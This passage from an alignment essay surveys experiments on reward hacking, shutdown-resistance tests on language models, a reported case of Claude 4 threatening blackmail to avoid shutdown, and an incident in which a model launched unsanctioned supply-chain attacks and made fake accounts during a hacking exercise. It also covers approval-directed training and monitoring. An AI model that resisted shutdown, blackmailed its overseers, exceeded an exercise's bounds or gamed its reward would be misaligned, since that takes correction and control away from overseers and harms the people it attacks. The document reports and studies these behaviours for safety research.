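Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, studied training on a visible reward, using a set of simple grid worlds converted to text. In some worlds, the visible reward differs from a hidden score that measures what the designers wanted. One world has a shortcut through a hazardous area and a supervisor who is only sometimes present. Four models, tested without special training, took the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there. GPT-5-mini, for example, averaged 28.1 on the visible reward and 13.4 on the hidden score.

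Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the visible reward. The visible reward rose, but the hidden score did not improve and sometimes fell. The models could already find a rewarding strategy quickly, and they settled on it before discovering a safer one. Neither larger models nor changes to the prompts and the training method solved the problem.

One of the worlds tests whether an agent resists interruption, though the two researchers used it only on models without the extra training. Qwen3-235B-Thinking got almost the highest possible hidden score, but they found from its reasoning that it had mistaken the square that triggers shutdown for an object to collect. It walked onto the square and, after shutting down, concluded that the object "must have been picked up", so its score was no evidence that it accepted shutdown.

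In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained agents on choices about shutdown, using Thornley's proposal that agents should have preferences only between histories of the same length. Their agents collect coins in a small grid before they shut down, and can press a button that delays the shutdown. Under an ordinary reward, an agent earns the value of the coins it collects, so it should press the button whenever the extra time lets it collect coins of greater total value.

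The alternative reward discourages an agent from choosing the same length again and again. The agent plays the same grid many times, and in round *i* a coin of value *c* earns

$$\lambda^{\,a-\frac{i-1}{k}}\left(\frac{c}{m}\right)$$

Here *k* is the number of lengths available, *a* is how many times the agent has already chosen its current length, *m* is the most coins it could collect at that length, and λ is 0.9. Suppose there are two lengths and the agent delayed shutdown in both of the first two rounds. In the third round, collecting every coin it can earns a reward of 0.9 if it delays shutdown again and about 1.11 if it doesn't. The agent can't remember the earlier rounds, so it can't alternate between lengths. Its best policy is to choose a length at random and then collect as many coins as it can.

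The team measured how evenly the agents chose between lengths, on a scale from 0 to 1. In grids they had not seen, agents trained with two standard algorithms scored 0.75 and 0.77. They were also 11% and 18% better than agents with the ordinary reward at collecting the coins available at their chosen length. A language model trained on written versions of the choice scored 0.96 for evenness and always collected the most it could.

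Training can therefore change how an agent makes choices about shutdown, and the change can carry over to new situations, at least in simple worlds. But a perfectly neutral agent still presses the delay button half the time in these grids. The case for its safety depends on Thornley's further argument that, in uncertain situations, the agent will act as if it couldn't affect the chance of shutdown.

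### Shutdown tests on language models

Developers train the leading language models on a mixture of human text, ratings and rewards for success, so tests of these models can show whether the combined result resembles a planner that ranks outcomes, but can't isolate the effect of any one kind of training. Thorstad discusses a 2026 experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model learned that requesting the next problem would run a script to shut it down. The experimenters counted a model as resisting shutdown if it still answered later problems.

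The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the user instructed them to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when the user added that it should comply even if this interrupted its task, and to 2% when the instruction to comply had priority over "literally any other instruction".

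Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, suspected that the models were unsure which instruction mattered more. The user had asked for answers to the maths problems, and shutting down would stop the model from giving them. They ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with up to 1,000 runs for each version. They used a stricter measure, counting the model as compliant only if it immediately asked for the next problem, which triggered the shutdown.

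| What the user told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may appear, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown has priority over everything else, and the model should keep asking for problems | 100% |
| The same, but a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |

With no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate in that setting is probably below 0.3%. The clearer instructions also removed resistance in o3 and o4-mini, over 500 runs each. All three models complied every time when the shutdown request came after they had finished the maths. In a third of the runs where Gemini didn't comply in the first version, its written reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle, which suggests another source of confusion.

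A member of Schlatter's team later wrote that both sides agreed the main cause was something like a drive to complete the task, not a general wish to survive. This offers limited reassurance, because Omohundro's chess robot also resists shutdown without any wish to survive. One reader of the DeepMind results likewise argued that the models had followed exactly the reasoning that instrumental convergence predicts, and that an explicit instruction had merely outweighed it.

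One of the DeepMind experimenters replied that it matters a great deal whether instructions can outweigh this reasoning. If users can state a limit in ordinary language and the model puts that limit ahead of the task, they can rule out the worst plans. The reader doubted that people could write such an instruction for every harmful shortcut a model might find. He also expected the reasoning to grow stronger as developers train models on longer tasks.

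The experiments don't show whether these models follow an instruction to shut down as a strict rule or give it a large but finite weight. In the off-button example, a finite penalty fails once the task becomes valuable enough. Telling Gemini that it would be wiped made shutdown worse for the model, but the task was still a set of easy maths problems. A better test would keep the instruction fixed and make the task more and more important.

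Thorstad adds that no serious harm was at stake in Schlatter's task, and that most of the resistance after the instructions were clarified came from one of the thirteen models. He considers the other twelve models' results possible evidence against widespread resistance. This is a fair reading of the maths task, but another experiment is harder to explain by unclear instructions. In 2025, researchers gave Anthropic's Claude 4 fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

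In another version, the researchers gave the models no particular goal and told them the replacement system had the same priorities. Most models still used blackmail. Some doubted the claim about the replacement, and others stated that self-preservation was critical. The researchers suspected a mix of causes, including faulty reasoning and distrust of the test.

Resistance to shutdown could even come from a concern about actions. Fortune (2026) reports on University of California research in which models acted to keep other models running. The researchers suggested that the models might have a general aversion to harming other agents, possibly learned from human writing. If so, the models resisted human control because they objected to taking part in a shutdown. The safety of an action-evaluating agent therefore depends on which actions it considers wrong.

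### Recognising harm and attacking anyway

The maths experiments used models from 2025. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave Anthropic's newer model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual safeguards against cyberattacks. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

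In the most serious case, the model attempted a supply-chain attack, which means slipping malicious code into software that other people rely on. AISI (2026) reports that the model submitted the code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The attempt caused no real-world harm.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise in simulation and questioned the model about it. Mythos 5 frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. While working on the task, it often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The team found similar results in models from other companies, though the problem was especially pronounced in Mythos 5.

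The model may have sincerely believed during the task that nobody was real. But its reasons were invalid, and it often gave the opposite answer when asked directly, so an honest mistake is less likely. The belief looks more like a self-serving excuse, although a model can write down a reason that had little to do with its choice.

This result supports Byrnes's warning that a system can know what people would approve of without caring. When asked, Mythos 5 could often recognise the harm, but that judgement did not control what it did next. The result also suggests a use for approval-directed designs. A separate copy of the model could assess each proposed step before it was carried out, and the program could block any step that the copy considered harmful. Such a check might have stopped many of these attacks, but it would not help when the copy judged wrongly or the acting model described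 its step misleadingly.

Newer models don't necessarily behave better in this respect. In September 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

### Training on consequences and training on rules

Developers who want an agent to evaluate actions could train it on principles for evaluating them. In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared four sets of principles on Mistral-7B, a small language model from 2023. They first trained it only to be helpful, after which more than 90% of its responses on a standard test of harmful requests were unsafe.

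The team then wrote four constitutions. Under the consequentialist one, only an act's results determine whether it is right. The deontological one contains prohibitions that hold whatever the results, even when breaking one would prevent others from breaking it more often. The virtue-based one calls for honesty and good judgement, and the subordinate one calls for obeying people and serving their goals. A larger model used each constitution to criticise and rewrite answers to the same requests, and the team trained copies of the small model on the rewritten answers.

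To see how far the training would generalise, the team trained some copies of the model on safety examples about only harassment or only illegal acts. These copies also became much safer on other kinds of request, including kinds the team had removed from their training. Even the worst copy gave harmful responses about 56 percentage points less often than the original model.

The copies also picked up the outlook behind the answers they were trained on. The team asked them whether they endorsed 360 statements about ethics, such as one about having a duty to follow moral rules whatever the consequences. Copies trained on consequentialist answers agreed more with utilitarian statements and less with statements about duty, and deontological training had the opposite effect. This happened even when the safety examples covered only one topic. The subordinate copies matched their constitution less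 clearly, partly because the one trained on a wide range of examples hedged so much.

Thornley worries that a trained aversion may be too narrow, so it is mildly encouraging that a few hundred examples on one topic changed the model's answers on many others. The experiment also suggests that developers can push a model towards judging acts by rules or by results. But it measured only how the copies responded to harmful requests and which statements they endorsed. None of the copies had an off button, resources to gather or a long task to finish. Mythos 5 shows that a model's judgement of an act can differ greatly from its conduct during a task.

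The safety scores could also be misleading about shutdown. Among the copies trained on a wide range of requests, the virtue-based one was the safest and the subordinate one was the least safe. But the virtue-based constitution tells the model to judge instructions for itself and to refuse to will its own shutdown as an act of humiliation, while the subordinate constitution tells it to accept human authority. The subordinate copy might therefore be the most likely to accept shutdown, even though it was the worst at refusing harmful requests. Putting all four copies through a shutdown task, and raising the value of the task each time, would show whether the rule-based copy keeps complying after the consequentialist one has stopped.

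## What is lost when the overseer's foresight limits the agent?

Even if an agent reliably leaves its off button alone, developers won't build it unless it is also good enough at its job. Christiano conceded from the start that an approval-directed agent's decisions are limited by whichever is less capable, the agent or its overseer. If AI systems become much more capable than people, the overseer will be the limit, and developers who choose this design will give up whatever the agent could have done beyond the overseer's understanding.

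The agent is limited by what the overseer can recognise as good, which can exceed what the overseer could do himself. A reader of the blog post on MONA, which trains each action on an overseer's forecast, asked whether the overseeing AI might as well pick the actions. Farquhar and colleagues replied that their agents' true scores rose during training, even in the loan task, where agent and overseer began as essentially the same model, so the agent ended up better than its overseer would have been. They added that some of the feedback did not come from the overseer, such as whether a loan decision was correct, so this is only modest evidence.

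Another reader distinguished ideas that people would never have thought of themselves from ideas that they could never have predicted would work. An agent can learn from approval to produce the first kind but not the second, because nobody would have rated the second kind highly in advance.

### Plans the overseer cannot judge

In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, Demski asked how approval-directed agents could compete with systems that plan ahead. Byrnes made the question more specific in *Act based approval directed agents for IDA skeptics*. A person can rate an invention after seeing it work without understanding it, but if the agent consults his opinion before acting, his ignorance affects its decision. Byrnes imagines an AI that is inventing nanotechnology and has to decide whether to explore "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances". The overseer has no idea what this means. Using a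 learned model of him doesn't help, because a more accurate model only reproduces his confusion more accurately.

One reader suggested rewarding the AI for explaining an unfamiliar concept clearly enough for the simulated overseer to rerun the experiments. The AI had to learn the concept too, so it must have built it from other concepts, which may be closer to ones people know. If no explanation works, the concept may be nonsense and the overseer should reject the plan. This is a good answer for ideas a few steps beyond current knowledge, but it is less helpful if the explanation would take several years to study. Demski called the problem of explaining an AI's learned models to people "its own pandora's box".

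Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* argues that to guide an AI's choice, the overseer needs to know what the AI knows, "and nothing more". Suppose the AI must choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. The overseer needs to know only the clues the AI has noticed about which box holds it. He can therefore oversee a weak agent with little knowledge, but he needs to know more as the agent learns more.

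Byrnes argued in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, written before the method had its present name, that this limit would cripple even ordinary engineering. In his example, an AI designing an aeroplane proposes to email the bolt supplier and ask at what temperature the factory tempers its steel. That may be exactly the right question, but someone reviewing this one step can't tell without learning a great deal about the design and metallurgy.

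The reviewer must also distinguish the useful email from perhaps a thousand that look much like it, because a myopically trained agent gains nothing from the aeroplane getting built. Suppose only one of the thousand would help, and the reviewer approves a useful email 90% of the time and a useless one 5% of the time. He will approve about 55 useless emails for every useful one, so his ratings will give the agent little reason to prefer the useful one.

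The overseer also has trouble judging requests for information. In Byrnes's example, the AI proposes spending $225 on a laser safety standard because it is unsure of a rule. The purchase makes sense only if the AI really is unsure, but the overseer can't tell whether it is. He can only ask whether he would be unsure in its place, so training rewards the AI for asking the questions he would need answered.

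Byrnes concluded that the loss of ability could be "potentially infinite" for powerful systems, meaning that they could do nothing significant. He allowed that it might be zero or even negative for the systems of the time, and he worried that his complaints had good answers he hadn't tried hard enough to find. Shah pointed out in the MONA discussion that the overseer can see the history of the agent's work, which is part of an answer. For the aeroplane, however, understanding that history might take almost as long as designing the plane.

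### Move 37

In the second game of its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a 37th move that looked like a blunder to top players. They understood only after the game that it was brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues use the move to show what their own method would give up. An expert rating each move when AlphaGo proposed it would have given this one a low rating, and an agent trained on those ratings would have learned not to play it. Training on wins could teach the move because it didn't require anyone to understand its purpose beforehand.

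Farquhar and colleagues also explain why Go is a special case. The reward in Go is exactly what the designers want, so a baffling strategy that keeps winning is good. Elsewhere the reward may be flawed, and a baffling strategy that earns a high reward may be a discovery or may exploit the flaw. They don't think people can always tell which it is, or even notice that they need to ask.

Whether to give up such strategies therefore depends on the stakes. Suppose nobody understands a certain strategy. If it is a real discovery, it is worth 10 units more than the best strategy people do understand, but if it exploits a flaw, it does 1,000 units of harm. Using it is worthwhile only if the chance that it is a discovery exceeds about 99%. In a board game, the harm is only one lost game, so the developer should let the program use strategies he doesn't understand.

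### One cycle of amplification

Christiano's main reply to the problem of a limited overseer is to let the overseer improve along with the agent. In amplification, a person judges the agent's work with help from copies of the current agent. Training then improves the agent according to that team's judgement, and copies of the improved agent join the team. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a version that trains on approval, where M is the current model and Amp(M) is the team, a person with access to M.

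In the aeroplane project, one cycle might begin with M proposing a steel for the wing bolts. The person can't judge this alone, so she splits the question up. She asks one copy of M what load the bolts carry, another how cold they get at altitude, and another how this steel behaves at that temperature. The last copy finds that it turns brittle, so she rates the proposal 0.2. Training then makes M less likely to make similar proposals. This training is still myopic. In the next cycle, the improved M helps her judge proposals she couldn't have judged before.

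The overseer doesn't have to rate everything herself. Hubinger notes that the model M can take her place a fixed share of the time, or whenever M is confident. His full proposal also trains M to reduce the probability of catastrophe as the team estimates it, and the team can take that estimate into account when giving approval.

The potential gain is large. Suppose a person has an hour to think about a decision and ten helpers, each as good as a person thinking for an hour. Together they do 11 hours of thinking. If training teaches M to match that team, a person with ten copies of M as helpers does 1 + 10 × 11 = 111 hours' worth, and the next round gives 1,111.

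This arithmetic holds only if every hard judgement splits into easier ones. Hubinger wondered whether some problems need sudden insights that no team can reproduce, though he raised this mainly about a related method in which M imitates the team. Approval may do better here, since people can often recognise a good idea that they couldn't have produced.

Mistakes can also compound. If each helper is right 99% of the time and the team needs ten correct answers, the team is right about 90% of the time. If a model is trained to match that team and its copies become the helpers in the next one, the next team is right only about 37% of the time, and the team after that almost never. The person can have helpers check each other's work, but copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes.

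The approval-based version has a weakness that imitation doesn't share. If M learned to imitate the team perfectly, the result would be equivalent to an enormous tree of people consulting each other. When M trains on approval, the tree also contains models that have learned to please whoever was judging them, and some of those models now advise the judge. Hubinger thought it would be quite difficult to guarantee that such a tree behaves well. He also warned that convincing but bad ideas might take a long time to fail, and that the method would look better than it was until they did. The experiments in which training made wrong answers more persuasive give that warning some support.

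### Would amplification scale?

Byrnes doesn't expect amplification to produce systems powerful enough to matter much for the dangers of superintelligence. He gave part of his reasoning in *You can’t imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), which considers a program that learns an Atari game by playing it. The program improves because its weights, the adjustable numbers in its network, keep changing over a million rounds. If developers train a second network to imitate the program's moves and then freeze that network's weights, Byrnes thinks it may copy how the program plays at a given stage, but not how the program improves. He thinks the only practical way to find out where millions of steps of learning lead is to carry them out.

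Byrnes applies this to language models with a thought experiment. Suppose a model is trained on text that contains no trace of linear algebra, then given the textbooks to read without any change to its weights. Every sentence explains one unfamiliar term using another. A person would spend months changing the "weights" in her mind until the sentences made sense, but the model has to process the textbooks from scratch each time it produces a word. Byrnes predicts that it couldn't go beyond the textbooks and would find its own notes just as hard to understand. If he is right, a team of such models has the same problem, because none of them can take in a new idea.

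One critic answered that a model can write notes suited to its own way of reading. Once it has worked out what a matrix is, it can record an explanation that it will understand quickly the next time, and reinforcement learning could teach it to write better ones. Byrnes replied that the textbooks already contain good explanations. The model processes each word through a fixed number of layers, and he thinks understanding eigenvectors from scratch takes more successive steps than those layers allow. The critic agreed that the models of the time were bad at this, but said that much valuable work, including most of the work needed to automate AI research, requires few new concepts.

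Nobody had run the linear algebra experiment when Byrnes described it, but a reader of his essay on approval used other evidence to suggest that the case against amplification might prove too much. The reader said that GPT-5.4 Pro had solved an open problem from the FrontierMath benchmark. OpenAI didn't build that model by amplification, and solving an open problem doesn't necessarily involve inventing a new field. But the result supports the reader's point that a system can do a lot with existing concepts.

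Byrnes's argument also applies less directly to Hubinger's approval-based version than to imitation. Training in that version updates the model's weights in every cycle and can reward ideas that no person would have had, and the person keeps learning too. So new concepts can enter the system, provided the team recognises their value when it first sees them. Byrnes's complaint about the bolts still applies to that condition, though the reviewer is better equipped.

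### Feedback on steps and on results

Mathematical reasoning was an early test of whether judging steps instead of results worsens performance. If a student's solution contains two errors that cancel out, feedback on the result (outcome supervision) marks it correct, while feedback on each step (process supervision) catches both errors. Jonathan Uesato and others proposed step-by-step feedback for mathematical reasoning in 2022, and in 2023 OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* reported that it led to better performance than feedback on results.

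That is encouraging, but OpenAI's researchers were training judges. A fixed model wrote many solutions to each problem, the judge chose one, and a program graded that solution's final answer. The researchers deliberately didn't use reinforcement learning to improve the model that wrote the solutions. The experiment shows that step-by-step labels produced a better judge, but it did not test whether an agent trained on steps would beat one trained on results. Process supervision can also give an action credit for later rewards, which MONA does not allow.

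*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) weakens the idea that feedback on steps is inherently better for learning. It proves that, under standard assumptions about how well the data cover the possibilities, learning from final results alone is statistically no harder. This is true even though a problem with ten steps and three options at each has 59,049 possible solutions but only 30 individual choices, which seems to suggest that a learner who sees only final results should need far more data. Where reliable results are available, a developer therefore can't count on step-by-step approval to speed up learning, and would have to choose it for safety.

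Developers increasingly train language models by reinforcement learning over many steps, as Farquhar and colleagues observed in 2025. The loss from switching to approval would depend on how much of a model's ability comes from rewards for results. A model would keep what it learned from human text, which Byrnes believes is most of its ability. But the rest can be decisive. In his example, a model would hardly ever find a hard proof without the later training. Some of that gain might survive a switch to approval, because judges would recognise many of the useful steps.

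The MONA experiments can't show how much developers would lose by using the method, because the team chose tasks on which ordinary training goes wrong. When a reader asked for tests on other tasks, Farquhar and colleagues said they had tried more realistic settings at the start but found it very hard to get any multi-step reinforcement learning to work on language models. They expected it had since become easier. Another reader asked why companies weren't already using the method if it worked. Shah didn't want to speculate about companies, but said that MONA will often lower the reward developers measure, and that there was not yet much serious reward hacking for it to prevent.

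### Where approval costs least

Training on approval sacrifices the most performance where a machine can check the result easily and exactly. In formal proof, a program verifies every line, so a reward for finished proofs is almost as well specified as a reward for winning at Go. An agent trained on a mathematician's opinion of each step would miss proofs whose intermediate steps looked pointless to him, and the checker would have caught the bad proofs anyway. But the checker verifies only the proof, so developers would still need some way to stop the agent if it could take over other people's computers to search faster.

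A developer loses least by training an agent on approval when there are no results to learn from. *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, by Ought, a research organisation that builds AI tools for reasoning, gives long-range forecasting, policy decisions and theoretical research as examples. A developer can't train an agent on whether its forecasts for 2060 come true, so he gives up little by training it on whether its reasoning looks sound.

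| Work | What the developer can check | What approval gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Whether the proof is valid | Proofs whose steps look unpromising |
| Programming | Whether the program passes its tests | Good methods that reviewers don't recognise, along with some ways of cheating the tests |
| Long-range policy | Little until years later | Very little, since there are few results to train on |

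In the last row, nobody finds out for years if the overseer's judgement is bad. Relying on approval loses little there because the alternative is poor, and the agent may be no better than the theories its overseer already believes.

People may face a similar limit. A reader of Byrnes's essay suggested that brilliant people such as John von Neumann and Terence Tao went into mathematics because others can check their work there, whereas few people can judge brilliant philosophy or long-term strategy. Byrnes thought this was part of the explanation, but added that some people simply enjoy thinking about numbers.

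Farquhar and colleagues recommend MONA mainly for cases where developers can't trust their measure of the outcome and can't be sure of spotting bad behaviour along the way. In January 2025 they considered it probably unnecessary for existing systems and advised developers to try better monitoring first. They made an exception for any safety property so important that even rare, disguised failures would be unacceptable. They compared training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, because the behaviour the monitor can't detect survives. They expected developers to need MONA more widely once they could no longer count on detecting and correcting reward hacking before it did catastrophic harm. Models have become far more capable since then, so these conditions are a better guide to when MONA is needed than the 2025 judgment about existing systems.

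A developer who follows this advice may also have rivals who don't. Byrnes gauges the disadvantage by imagining two companies, one that insists on approval training and one that builds the most powerful AI it can, and asking how far ahead the second would get. Farquhar and colleagues hope that a coalition would support a more cautious design if people were confident it could still give them what they want, though they call this "a hope and a gamble; not a guarantee".
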